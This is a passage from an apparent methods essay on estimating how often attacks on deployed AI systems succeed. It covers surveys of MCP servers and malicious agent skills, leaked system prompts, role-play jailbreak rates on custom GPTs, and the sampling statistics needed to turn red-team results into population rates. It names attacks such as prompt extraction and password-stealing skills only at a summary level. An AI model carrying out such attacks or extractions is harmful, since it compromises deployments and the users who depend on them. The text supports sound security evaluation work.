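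*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) combined eleven sources, including scans, package registries and marketplaces, to find running MCP servers. It confirmed 640 of them over four rounds in July 2026, about 3% of the more than 21,000 that the scanning company Censys had counted in May. Of the 464 servers confirmed in the third round, 41.6% did not respond three days later. The number confirmed had more than tripled in the three days before that round, so some of these servers may have been only temporarily unreachable.

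An owner who leaves a server open hasn't agreed to an attack on it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act both prohibit unauthorized access to computers, so an evaluator should normally get the owner's permission first. Xu and colleagues only asked each server for its version and its list of models, and sent no prompts. This kind of research can count deployments but can't produce an attack success rate. Padilla did attack live servers, but limited the tests to showing that a flaw existed without changing anything, and reported the flaws to the maintainers.

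### Flaws in code and successful attacks

Studies of these lists report very different shares of "vulnerable" entries, largely because they define the word differently. Liu, Wang and colleagues scanned 31,132 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and reported that 26.1% had at least one vulnerability. Their definition included both malicious code and careless practices, such as requesting more permissions than a skill needs.

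A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces and looked only for deliberate malice. A scan flagged 4,287 of them. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated environment with fake passwords to steal, and 762 did something suspicious. Manual review confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the skills collected. The earlier study's share is more than 160 times as large, but neither figure measures the share of agents that an attacker could take over.

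One publisher was responsible for 54% of the 157 malicious skills, so counting publishers would give yet another result. The unit counted also affects scan results. Holzbauer and colleagues found that at least one scanner had flagged each of 19% of the skills on Skills.sh, but 46% of the projects contained a flagged skill, since a project with many skills has more chances to be flagged.

Scanners also make mistakes. Kraishan's scanner reported a high-severity problem in 11.1% of MCP servers. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged 56% of them real. The share was lowest for command injection, at 7 out of 42. Correcting for false alarms lowered the estimated share of servers with a high-severity problem to about 7.6%. Even a real flaw may be in code that an attacker can't reach.

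Lists can appear to differ because they were checked with different scanners. The share of skills reported as malicious or suspicious was 46.8% on the marketplace ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory, but each marketplace uses its own scanners. When Holzbauer and colleagues ran a single scanner from Cisco on the first two, it flagged 16.7% of skills on ClawHub and 14.0% on Skills.sh. A second tool, based on a language model, found a larger gap, with 38.8% flagged on ClawHub and 27.3% on Skills.sh. Part of the original gap between these two marketplaces therefore came from their scanners, but the two tools give different estimates of how much.

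Five scanners all examined the same 27,111 skills. At least one flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. Holzbauer and colleagues then took 2,887 cases that two tools had flagged and compared each skill with the project around it. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That share can't serve as an estimate for all skills, because the cases had already been flagged.

The table compares the main results.

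| Study | Entry | Number examined | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | Custom GPT | About 4,650 | Gave in to a role-play jailbreak | 96.5% |
| Padilla | Running MCP server | 414 | Lacked OAuth, a standard login method | 91.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | Address running Ollama | About 16,000 | Ran a version older than a certain security fix | 41% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Skill | 31,132 | Matched a risky pattern in a scan | 26.1% |
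| Kraishan | MCP server's code | 14,353 | Matched a high-severity pattern in a scan | 11.1% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Skill | 98,380 | Flagged by a scan, then confirmed as malicious | 0.16% |

Only the first row gives an attack success rate, and it counts deployments. Padilla also carried out attacks and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities in the 414 servers. One server can have several flaws, so the share of vulnerable servers could be lower than 16%. Padilla attacked the server software directly and excluded prompt injections against the agents that use it. A server without OAuth may still require another kind of login.

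None of the last four rows could supply the pᵢ in the population formula. At best they help an evaluator decide where to look.

### Collections of system prompts

A collection of system prompts is a list of texts. Some builders share their prompts, and other prompts become public when someone gets a chatbot to reveal them. Such a collection could be large. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) cites a five-month study of the top 10,000 custom GPTs, which reported that nearly 90% of system prompts were exposed.

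These collections are convenient to test because an evaluator can give a published prompt to a model through an ordinary account and attack the result without touching anybody else's system. The model provider's terms still apply, and a leaked prompt may raise questions of copyright or confidentiality. The larger problem is that the test copy lacks the original's tools, files and filters, and sometimes uses a different model. The collection may also contain several versions of one prompt, prompts for products that no longer exist, and texts that a chatbot made up when someone asked for its instructions.

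A collection of leaked prompts has a further bias, because every deployment in it has already fallen to one attack. Suppose that half of all deployments are weakly protected, with an 80% chance of having leaked their prompt and a 40% chance of falling to some other attack. For the other half the chances are 20% and 10%. The second attack succeeds on 25% of the whole population. But four fifths of the leaked prompts come from the weak half, so the rate among them is

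0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%.

A collection of prompts that builders shared voluntarily avoids this bias, but it leaves out companies that treat their prompts as trade secrets.

### A provider's own logs

The company that runs a model for its customers is best placed to see how they configure it, because each request usually includes the system prompt and tool descriptions. The company could group requests that have the same prompt and tools to make a fairly complete list of the deployments on its own service, including how heavily people use each one.

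Such a list would still need cleaning. A system prompt that includes the date or the user's name changes with each day or user, so one deployment could appear as thousands. A developer may also have several accounts, or run a test version alongside the real product. Besides downloaded copies, the list might miss customers who use the model through another company's cloud service or whose contracts forbid the provider from keeping their data. The logs also don't show filters that customers run on their own machines, or what a tool called "send_message" can do.

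A provider could rebuild a configuration in its own laboratory, with imitation tools and invented data, and attack that copy. Privacy law and customer contracts limit what the provider may take from the logs, and attacking a customer's live product would still require the customer's consent. An outside evaluator needs the provider either to draw the sample and run the tests, or to give the evaluator the access to do both.

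The main obstacle to measuring a population rate is that public lists leave out private deployments. An insurance company's claims assistant or a law firm's document reader has no page in a public store. It may use skills from a private collection, and it sits behind a login where a scan can't find it. Liu, Chen and colleagues say their data doesn't cover private or enterprise skills, and the other public lists have the same gap. These deployments probably have access to more valuable data than a hobbyist's chatbot does, but they may also be better protected, so it's unclear whether leaving them out makes the measured rate too high or too low.

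Model providers can see many of these deployments but publish little about them. An outsider can't look up what share of a model's deployments can read email, or how many of those have a filter. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting each test scenario by how often it occurs in real use, which requires this kind of information. Without it, an outside evaluator can draw a random sample only from public deployments, and can at best put bounds on the attack success rate for the rest.

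## Drawing a random sample and weighting it

Suppose a model provider has cleaned up its logs, and an evaluator has a usable list of 10,000 deployments. Attacking all of them would cost too much, so the evaluator has to choose some. How the evaluator chooses them determines what the results can show about the rest of the list. Survey statisticians argued for decades over whether to choose by judgment or by chance.

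### What makes a sample representative

In 1895 Anders Kiaer, the first director of Norway's statistics office, told a meeting of the International Statistical Institute that studying a carefully chosen part of a population could replace a full count. *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling* (Brewer, 2014) describes the hostile reception. Most statisticians at the time believed only a complete census was of any use. By 1925 the Institute had accepted sampling, but it let investigators decide whether to draw units at random or pick them deliberately (purposive selection).

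Purposive selection uses what the investigator already knows. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) gives the example of estimating the average length of people's right arms when their left arms have already been measured. Picking people whose left arms are close to the average length will give a good estimate, whereas a random draw might include too many tall people.

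The method did badly in a large test. The Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to choose which records of the 1921 census to keep before the rest were destroyed. They kept 29 of Italy's 214 districts, chosen so that their averages on seven characteristics matched the national averages. The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, pointed out that the averages of other characteristics often matched poorly. The spread of values matched even worse, including for the seven characteristics used to choose the districts.

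A sample of deployments can go wrong in the same way. In the earlier example of email access and filters, the population rate was 10% if the filters were all on the deployments with email access. An evaluator could pick a sample in which exactly half the deployments read email and exactly half have a filter, as in the population, but the filters are all on the deployments that don't read email. That sample would give a rate of 27.5%.

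Neyman argued for random selection because it lets the investigator calculate how large the error is likely to be without assuming anything about the population. He proposed calling a sampling method representative if it yields confidence intervals that are wrong no more often than a limit set in advance, "whatever the unknown properties of the population". A random sample can still be badly off, but the investigator knows how often that will happen. Neyman thought purposive selection could sometimes produce perfect results through intuition and luck, but it doesn't let the investigator know how often it will fail.

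People use "representative" in several other senses. Chasalow and Levy, drawing on work by the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller, mention a typical case, a miniature of the population, coverage of the population's variety, and simple praise for the data. The choice of sense changes the attack success rate in the running example, where 70% of deployments are plain chats (attacks succeed 5% of the time), 25% are document readers (30%) and 5% are email agents (80%). The typical deployment is a plain chat, which gives a rate of 5%. A miniature of the population gives 15%, and a sample with one deployment of each kind, which covers the variety, gives 38%. An evaluator who describes the targets as representative should therefore explain how they were chosen.

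### Known probabilities and the weights they give

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and none of the chances is zero. The chances can be unequal. The main designs are:

- **Simple random sampling.** Every possible set of 300 deployments is equally likely, so each deployment on the list has a 3% chance of selection.
- **Stratified sampling.** The evaluator sorts the list into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each.
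- **Size-proportional sampling.** A deployment's chance of selection is proportional to some measure of its size, such as its number of sessions. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling*, a course text, gives the example of counting job openings in a city. Most firms are small but large firms have many of the openings, so it helps to give large firms a greater chance.

If the chances are unequal, the plain average of the results is biased toward the deployments with the higher chances. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave their names to the standard correction. Let yᵢ be 1 if the attack on deployment i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let πᵢ be the chance that deployment i ends up in the sample. With N deployments on the list, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the population rate is

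P̂ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum covers only the sampled deployments. Each result gets the weight 1/πᵢ, which Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, suggest thinking of as the number of units in the population that the sampled unit represents.

Suppose the evaluator draws 100 deployments of each kind. The list has 7,000 plain chats, 2,500 document readers and 500 email agents, so the chances of selection are 1 in 70, 1 in 25 and 1 in 5. On average, 5 attacks succeed against the plain chats, 30 against the document readers and 80 against the email agents. The weighted total is

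70 × 5 + 25 × 30 + 5 × 80 = 350 + 750 + 400 = 1,500,

which is 15% of 10,000. The unweighted average is 115 successes in 300 attacks, or 38%.

The correction works whichever deployments are weak. Deployment i adds yᵢ/πᵢ to the sum with probability πᵢ and otherwise adds nothing, so on average it adds πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ. The average of the sum is therefore the true total over the whole list. This means an evaluator can oversample the deployments that are hardest to defend without biasing the estimate, as long as they keep the weights and use them.

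The evaluator can use the same sample for other estimands by replacing 1/N in the formula with wᵢ, each deployment's weight in the estimand. Sometimes the sampling design makes this unnecessary. In the running example, if the evaluator draws deployments in proportion to their sessions, the plain average of the results estimates the use-weighted rate of 30%. To estimate the 15% rate instead, the evaluator must give each email agent a seventh of the weight of a plain chat, because it has seven times as many sessions.

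An unbiased estimate is right on average over all possible samples, but the estimate from any one sample can be far off. In a Penn State example, three farms grow a total of 42 units of wheat. Two draws with unequal chances have nine possible outcomes. The Horvitz-Thompson estimates range from 17 to 55, and their average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is exactly 42. Large weights make these errors larger. Suppose the evaluator thinks a deployment is safe and gives it a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection. If it is drawn and the attack succeeds, that success counts as 1,000 successes and adds 10 percentage points to the estimate.

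Some statisticians don't accept that inference should rest on selection probabilities. In 1970 Richard Royall argued for relying on a model of the population instead. His school objects that the survey's designer chooses the probabilities arbitrarily, so they can't carry information about the population. Defenders of random sampling replied with an example in which a barely detectable error in such a model substantially distorted the results. Brewer thinks models help most with small samples, while the Horvitz-Thompson estimator protects against a wrong model as the sample grows, and recommends combining them. Nobody has a well-tested model of which deployments are vulnerable, so known selection probabilities seem the safer basis for an attack success rate from several hundred targets.

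### Dividing 300 targets among the kinds

How precise the estimate is depends on how the evaluator divides the targets. Suppose there are 300 of them and each gets one independent attack. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, and about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors. For a simple random sample of n deployments it is

√[P(1 − P)/n] = √(0.15 × 0.85/300) = 2.1 percentage points.

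For a stratified sample, with nₕ targets from a kind that makes up a share wₕ of the list and has success rate pₕ, it is

√[Σ wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ].

| Design | Plain chats | Document readers | Email agents | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 210 | about 75 | about 15 | 2.1 points |
| Strata in proportion to the list | 210 | 75 | 15 | 1.8 points |
| Neyman's allocation | 159 | 120 | 21 | 1.7 points |
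| Equal numbers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.9 points |

With the right weights, all four designs give estimates centered on 15%.

A simple random sample might contain 8 email agents or 22, and the estimate rises or falls with that number. Proportional stratification fixes the number at 15. Zhu (2023) shows in lecture notes that stratifying improves precision by removing the variation between the strata's averages, so the improvement is largest when those averages differ most. Here the variance (the square of the standard error) falls by 26%, about as much as it would if a simple random sample had 100 more targets.

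Neyman showed that the variance is lowest when the number of targets from each stratum is proportional to the stratum's size times the standard deviation within it. For a single attack, the standard deviation is √[p(1 − p)], which is 0.22 for plain chats, 0.46 for document readers and 0.40 for email agents. Results vary most for document readers, so they get 120 targets instead of 75. If some targets cost more to test, the evaluator also divides by the square root of the cost. If an email agent costs 25 times as much to test as a plain chat, the number of email agents relative to plain chats falls to a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

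Taking equal numbers from each stratum is slightly less precise than Neyman's allocation for estimating the 15%, but much more precise for some other estimates. The standard error of the email agents' rate is about 10 points with 15 agents and 4 points with 100. The standard error of the use-weighted rate of 30% is 3.0 points with proportional strata and 2.2 with equal numbers. Neyman recommended proportional strata when nobody knows in advance what the data will be used to estimate, because an adjustment that suits one estimate can make another less precise.

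Neyman's allocation also requires the standard deviations before the test. *TS-Neyman* (2026) notes that in practice investigators learn them from the same samples they use for the estimate, so they have to revise the allocation as they go. A small first sample can badly distort the allocation. If the evaluator starts by attacking 20 plain chats, there is a 36% chance that every attack fails. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would assign no further targets to plain chats, which make up 70% of the list.

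Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* by adding a constant to every estimated standard deviation. They estimate the standard deviations from a smaller model's answers before testing the larger model, and their final estimate is unbiased even if those estimates are poor. Their method reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. They sampled test questions, and deployments might behave differently, but the size of the gain is plausible. In the running example, even knowing the standard deviations exactly lowers the variance by only 35% compared with a simple random sample.

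### Many attacks on few deployments

Building a test copy of a deployment can take much more work than attacking it, so evaluators have a reason to build only a few copies and attack each one many times. To see how this affects the estimate, suppose an evaluator draws n deployments at random from a very long list and makes K independent attacks on each.

The measured rate for one deployment differs from the population rate P for two reasons. The deployment's true rate pᵢ may be above or below P, and the K attacks may be lucky or unlucky. The variance of the true rates is the between-deployment variance,

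B = Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − P)².

Luck in the attacks adds a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. Averaged over deployments this is W/K, where W is the within-deployment variance,

W = Σ wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Luck averages out to zero whatever the deployment's true rate, so the two variances simply add up to B + W/K. Taking the mean of n deployments divides this by n:

variance of the estimate = B/n + W/(nK).

The first term depends only on the number of deployments, and the second on the total number of attacks. If all deployments of the same kind are equally vulnerable, B is 0.034 and W is 0.094 in the running example. The table shows different ways of using 3,000 attacks.

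| Deployments | Attacks on each | Standard error | Equivalent number of attacks on separate deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.7 points | 3,000 |
| 300 | 10 | 1.2 points | 887 |
| 30 | 100 | 3.4 points | 110 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10.6 points | 11 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 18.4 points | 4 |

With a single deployment, raising the number of attacks from 3,000 to a million would leave the standard error at 18.4 points. The evaluator couldn't detect this from the results, because measuring how much deployments differ requires at least two.

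Neyman made a similar point about Gini and Galvani's 29 large districts by comparing sampling to gambling. A gambler who stakes £100 on one even bet can't predict the result, but one who makes a hundred £1 bets can be fairly sure of winning or losing no more than £15 or £20. For a survey of Polish workers, Neyman advised drawing from 123,383 small census districts of about 250 people each, and the final sample contained 1,621 of them.

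The design effect measures how much a design raises or lowers the variance compared with a simple random sample of the same number of attacks, each on a separate deployment. For K attacks on each deployment it is

1 + (K − 1)ρ, where ρ = B/(B + W).

Here ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between deployments, 26% in the running example. With ten attacks per deployment, the design effect is 3.4, so 3,000 attacks are only as informative as 887 independent ones. If every deployment had the same success rate, ρ would be 0 and a repeated attack would be as informative as an attack on a new deployment. Repeated attacks would add nothing if ρ were 1, which would happen if every attack succeeded on a tenth of deployments and none succeeded on the rest. A design effect can also be below 1, such as the 0.74 for proportional strata.

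An evaluator can estimate ρ by attacking at least some of the deployments more than once, and the large differences that researchers have measured between system prompts suggest that it is often far from zero. The best number of attacks per deployment then depends on costs. If setting up a deployment costs as much as c attacks, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

K = √(c × W/B).

In the running example, the best number of attacks per deployment is about 5 if setting up a deployment costs as much as 10 attacks, and about 17 if it costs as much as 100. After that, the money is better spent on another deployment.

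The same reasoning applies to attack texts. If the evaluator sends one text to every deployment, an unusually good or bad text affects all the results, and adding deployments won't average this out.

### When no attack succeeds

If all 300 attacks fail, the estimate is 0% and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain. It is more useful to ask how high the true rate could be without making this result surprising. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n independent attacks all fail, to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

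p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the rule of three, and Kaur credits the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 300 attacks, the 95% upper bound is about 1%.

The rule applies to the population only if each attack targets a separate, randomly drawn deployment. The table shows how high the population rate could be after 300 failed attacks under other designs.

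| How the 300 attacks were distributed | 95% upper bound on the population rate |
|---|---|
| One on each of 300 random deployments | 1% |
| One on each of 100 random deployments of each kind | 2.1% |
| Ten on each of 30 random deployments | 9.5% |
| All on one random deployment | 95% |

With 100 deployments of each kind, a weakness that affects only plain chats could show up in 100 deployments instead of about 210. With 30 deployments, the bound has to allow for attacks always succeeding on some deployments and never on the rest. If attacks always succeeded on 9.5% of deployments, 30 random draws would miss all of those deployments one time in twenty. The 300 attacks on one deployment put the success rate for that deployment below 1%, but they can't rule out that nearly all the others are vulnerable.

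Even with the 1% bound, attacks could succeed much more often on a small group of deployments. A simple random sample of 300 would include about 15 email agents, and if all 15 attacks on them failed, that would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 18% on email agents.

A run of harmless outputs is also weak evidence that a low harm rate has fallen further. Kaur compares a rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%. After 520 harmless outputs, the odds in favor of the higher rate are still 77% of what they were before the test, so the test would barely support a developer's claim to have halved the rate.

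Published reports of zero successful attacks often lack the information needed to apply the rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in AI developers' reports. OpenAI's results came from repeated runs on a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, each attempted up to 30 times, and the number of attempts in Google's Gemini report varied from 5 to 30 depending on the task. None of these counts can be used in the formula as a number of independent trials. A 0% reported without a denominator might not mean zero successes, since 2 successes in 500 attacks also round to 0%.

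### Deciding when to stop

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator fixed the number of attacks in advance. In practice an evaluator may want to stop once the answer is clear, or continue if it isn't, but stopping rules can badly distort the estimate. In the running example, an evaluator who attacks random deployments until the first success, and then reports one success divided by the number of attacks, will report 33% on average instead of 15%.

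Checking the results repeatedly also makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time if the evaluator calculates it once. With ten evenly spaced checks, at least one interval misses about 19% of the time. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals wide enough that, with 95% probability, all of them contain the true value however long the test runs, so the evaluator can stop at any point.

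The evaluator may also want to change which deployments to attack during the test. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, separates the target mixture, which defines the quantity to be estimated, from the probabilities used to choose the next test. The target mixture stays fixed. Hait's method is for comparing two systems, but its weighting also works for a single rate:

1. Before each attack, set the probability of drawing each kind of deployment. These probabilities may depend on all earlier results, but every kind in the target mixture needs a probability above zero.
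2. Draw a kind, pick a random deployment of that kind, and attack it.
3. Multiply the result by the kind's share of the target mixture, divided by the probability of drawing it.

The average of these weighted results is an unbiased estimate of the target rate for any number of attacks fixed in advance. A confidence sequence built on the same results lets evaluators stop early.

Suppose the evaluator makes 150 attacks in proportion to the list, sees that email agents are weak, and makes another 150 with 80% on email agents and 10% on each of the other kinds. The unweighted success rate would be 41%. In the second half, a success on a plain chat gets a weight of 0.70/0.10 = 7, and one on an email agent gets 0.05/0.80 = 0.06. These weights bring the average back to 15%, but each weighted result in the second half has more than three times the variance of a result from a randomly drawn deployment.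 The shift therefore helps the evaluator learn about email agents but makes the estimate of the population rate less precise.

For a single target mixture, Hait recommends as a default drawing the sample from the mixture itself, so that no result needs a weight, and calculating one confidence sequence. Keeping a separate sequence for each kind lets the evaluator report on every kind and change the mixture afterward, but it takes many more tests to reach a conclusion, at least about J times as many in a simplified case with J equally common kinds.

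An evaluator who can name the possible mixtures in advance needs fewer attacks. Suppose plain chats, document readers and email agents make up 70%, 25% and 5% of deployments but 40%, 40% and 20% of use, and the evaluator wants both averages. Under Hait's rule, the evaluator takes the larger share for each kind (70%, 40% and 20%) and divides it by the sum of the three, 130%. The evaluator would then draw plain chats 54% of the time, document readers 31% and email agents 15%. One set of attacks gives both rates, and no result has a weight above 1.3 in either.

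## Testing on targets picked by hand

Many evaluators have no usable list of deployments, or can test only a few dozen targets, so they pick the targets themselves. They often pick hard ones, but "hard" can mean hard to attack, which lowers the attack success rate, or hard to defend, which raises it.

### Hard for the attacker or hard for the defender

A hand-picked test case can be hard for the attacker, because the target resists attack, or hard for the defender, because earlier systems failed on it. Researchers with a new attack method might choose well-defended systems, because breaking a weak one would not be impressive. A developer looking for weaknesses in a new model might collect the prompts that succeeded against the old one.

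Choosing targets that resist attack lowers the success rate, and choosing cases where defenders failed raises it. In the running example, the population rate is 15%. A "challenging" test could consist only of plain chats, which are the hardest to attack, and give a rate of 5%, or only of email agents, which are the hardest to defend, and give 80%.

Many developers publish the share of safe responses instead of the share of successful attacks. A test set that is hard for the defender lowers the first and raises the second, so readers also need to check which one a "low score" refers to.

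### Why evaluators want hard cases

A test in which almost every attack fails is bad at distinguishing good defenses from very good ones. Suppose attacks on one system succeed twice as often as attacks on another. If the rates are 20% and 10%, about 200 attacks on each system give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, the same chance requires about 23,500 attacks on each.

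Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, make a similar point about accuracy. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but detecting the smaller gain takes a far larger test. They conclude that benchmarks need to be much harder, much larger or both.

OpenAI has moved to harder sets for this reason. In December 2024, its models GPT-4o and o1 responded almost perfectly to its standard set of requests for forbidden content. The *o1 system card* (2024), the safety document published with the model, also used harder sets, including one from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. For each kind of harmful content, OpenAI took the 200 conversations whose last user message scored highest on its moderation software.

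When OpenAI released GPT-5, it announced that it would soon stop publishing results for the standard set, which was no longer useful for detecting small improvements. The replacement, Production Benchmarks, uses conversations that represent difficult cases from real use.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports harassment results for both the hard set and ordinary use. GPT-5.5 gave unsafe responses to 17.8% of the harassment prompts in the Production Benchmarks, which are the hard set. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, OpenAI took recent conversations with the previous model, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last response in each, and labeled the new responses automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of turns would potentially violate the harassment policy, which makes the rate on the hard set about 320 times as high. To collect 100 unsafe responses for study, OpenAI would need about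 560 prompts from the hard set or nearly 180,000 turns of ordinary conversation.

Neither figure is strictly an attack success rate, since most users aren't attacking anything. OpenAI calls the method behind the lower figure experimental and says its estimates sometimes have significant biases. But the figures differ by a factor of 320, which is too large a gap to attribute to labeling errors alone.

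OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.5 card that error rates on the Production Benchmarks do not represent average traffic. The benchmarks "were deliberately created to be difficult" and were built around cases where existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning.

A reader can't calculate the 0.056% from the 17.8%. Weighting the results can recover the population rate only if the evaluator knows the selection probabilities, and cases chosen for their difficulty usually have none. In the WildChat set, the conversation ranked 201st in its category had no chance of selection, so weighting the first 200 can't account for it. A reader also can't apply the factor of 320 between the two rates elsewhere, because it could be very different for another model or kind of harm.

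The same problem affects measured improvements. On the harassment prompts, the share of unsafe responses was 21.0% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 17.8% for GPT-5.5, a relative reduction of about 15%. Even if that difference isn't due to chance, harassment in ordinary use could have fallen by much more or much less.

### Retesting what failed once

Many hard sets consist of cases where a system failed before. Suppose an attack on any of 1,000 deployments succeeds 20% of the time. An evaluator attacks each one once, succeeds against about 200, and keeps those as a hard subset. If the evaluator attacks the subset again, about 40 of the attacks will succeed, which is still 20%. The rate will be the same for the other 800 deployments, because the 200 were no weaker than the rest and the first attacks on them succeeded by chance.

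Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Its strength depends on how much the deployments differ. If attacks always succeeded against 200 of the 1,000 deployments and never against the other 800, they would succeed against all 200 again.

The general formula is short. Deployment i falls in the first round with probability pᵢ and again in the second with the same probability, so a share Σ wᵢpᵢ² of all deployments falls twice. Dividing by the share P that fell the first time gives the retest rate:

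Σ wᵢpᵢ² / P = P + B/P.

B is the between-deployment variance from the previous section. If all deployments are equally vulnerable, B is zero and the retest rate equals P.

In the running example, one attack on each of 1,000 deployments breaks about 35 plain chats, 75 document readers and 40 email agents. A second round of attacks breaks about 2 of those chats, 22 of the readers and 32 of the agents again. That is 37.5% of the 150, above the population rate of 15% but below the 100% of the first round. The second round also breaks 11% of the 850 deployments that withstood the first. As with an apparent weakest deployment, the remedy is to report only new attempts.

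Selecting test cases by past failure also distorts comparisons between an old system and a new one. Suppose 200 of the same 1,000 attack prompts succeed against each of two models, and a given prompt always has the same result on a given model. If the two models' failures are unrelated, about 40 prompts will succeed against both. A developer who builds a test from the 200 prompts that succeeded against the old model will measure an attack success rate of 100% for the old model and about 20% for the new one, although they are equally vulnerable.

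OpenAI's static jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra has this problem, and OpenAI acknowledges it. The company had attacker models write jailbreaks against its earlier models, then gave the same fixed prompts to Astra. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, which the system card describes as expected because the prompts were meant to beat earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This helps to show that Astra didn't only learn to resist attackers it had trained against, but Astra still had the advantage that the attackers were targeting other models.

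A fairer rule for comparing two models is to keep every prompt that succeeds against at least one of them. In the example, this leaves 360 prompts, and each model fails on 200 of them, or 56%. Both rates are too high, but by the same factor, so the comparison is still valid. OpenAI used a similar rule for a jailbreak test of GPT-5.2, removing the prompts on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe.

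The rule allows a fair comparison only among the models used to select the prompts. A third model that is equally vulnerable, but whose failures are unrelated to those of the other two, would fail on only 20% of the 360 prompts. The rest of its failures would be on the 640 prompts that the developer discarded.

### Benchmarks built from winning attacks

The organizers of a red-teaming competition can build a benchmark from attacks that have already worked. The organizers of the Agent Red Teaming challenge did this with some of the winning attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports success rates near 100% for the benchmark on every agent tested, although only about 3.4% of attempts in the competition had worked.

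Most of that gap comes from selection, because a set of winners leaves out the 97% of attempts that failed. If the winners had been no better than the other attempts, only about 3% of them would have worked a second time. Luck alone therefore can't explain a rate near 100%, unless the benchmark counts a success whenever any of many attempts works. The organizers also found that successful attacks often worked on other agents.

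Such a benchmark is useful for regression testing, in which a developer checks that a new version still resists the attacks that worked on an old one. It is less useful for ranking agents when nearly every attack succeeds against all of them, because success rates near 100% can differ only slightly, as can rates near zero.

The rate can also drop quickly once developers know the attacks. The Google DeepMind tests showed that attacks from a public arena now rarely work on recent Gemini models. Testing with winning attacks can therefore make one system look much weaker than it is and another much stronger.

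### Letting models choose the test cases

Collecting failures by hand is slow, so researchers often run a model on a large set of test items and remove the ones it gets right. This method is called adversarial filtering, and the model is called the adversary. Most of the evidence comes from language tests with no attacker, but the same selection happens when a developer keeps only the attack prompts that succeed against a particular model.

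Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran an experiment with 18 adversaries and four tests. Their filter works in rounds:

1. The adversary converts each test item into a list of numbers.
2. Many simple classifiers learn to predict the answers from these numbers, each using a different random part of the training data.
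3. The filter removes the test items that most of the classifiers get right.
4. The process repeats until few items are left to remove.

Filtering with a stronger adversary generally left items that were harder for other models as well as for the adversary. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%.

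The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to another. Phang and colleagues attribute part of this to the narrow range of scores. Nearly all fell between 35% and 45%, so a few items can move a model several places. But a model did especially badly when the adversary came from the same pretrained base. Except for the weakest models, which had no room to fall, nearly every model dropped several places under its own filter, and none rose.

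Something similar happened when people wrote test items to fool a particular model. On two rounds of the ANLI test, most models scored at about chance, but RoBERTa-Large, the model the writers were trying to fool, scored clearly below chance. Phang and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from this part of the study because only two of the models in it had served as adversaries for such tests.

Filtering also selects disputed items. Five people had labeled each MNLI item, and they agreed less often on the items that survived the filter, especially when the filter used strong adversaries. Some of these items may be ambiguous or have the wrong label. The equivalent in a test of attacks is a case where the judge is wrong about whether the response was harmful.

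Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 1% of 10,000 prompts, and the judge catches all of them but also flags 1% of the safe responses. The "hard" set then contains 100 real failures and 99 false alarms, so about half of it is judge errors. If the judge makes the same mistakes next time, retesting won't remove them. OpenAI found errors of this kind when the share of safe responses on its hate prompts fell from 94.3% for the previous model to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. The cause was requests to translate hateful text, which don't violate the company's policies. People should therefore review a filtered set before anyone publishes a rate from it.

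Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A new model can rank first by making fewer errors than the adversary (the model used to select the examples) or merely different ones, because the filter removes items that only the new model would get wrong. The filter also removes tests of skills that the adversary has mastered, even if those skills are essential to the task. In the extreme, an evaluator could make any imperfect model score zero by testing it only on its own errors.

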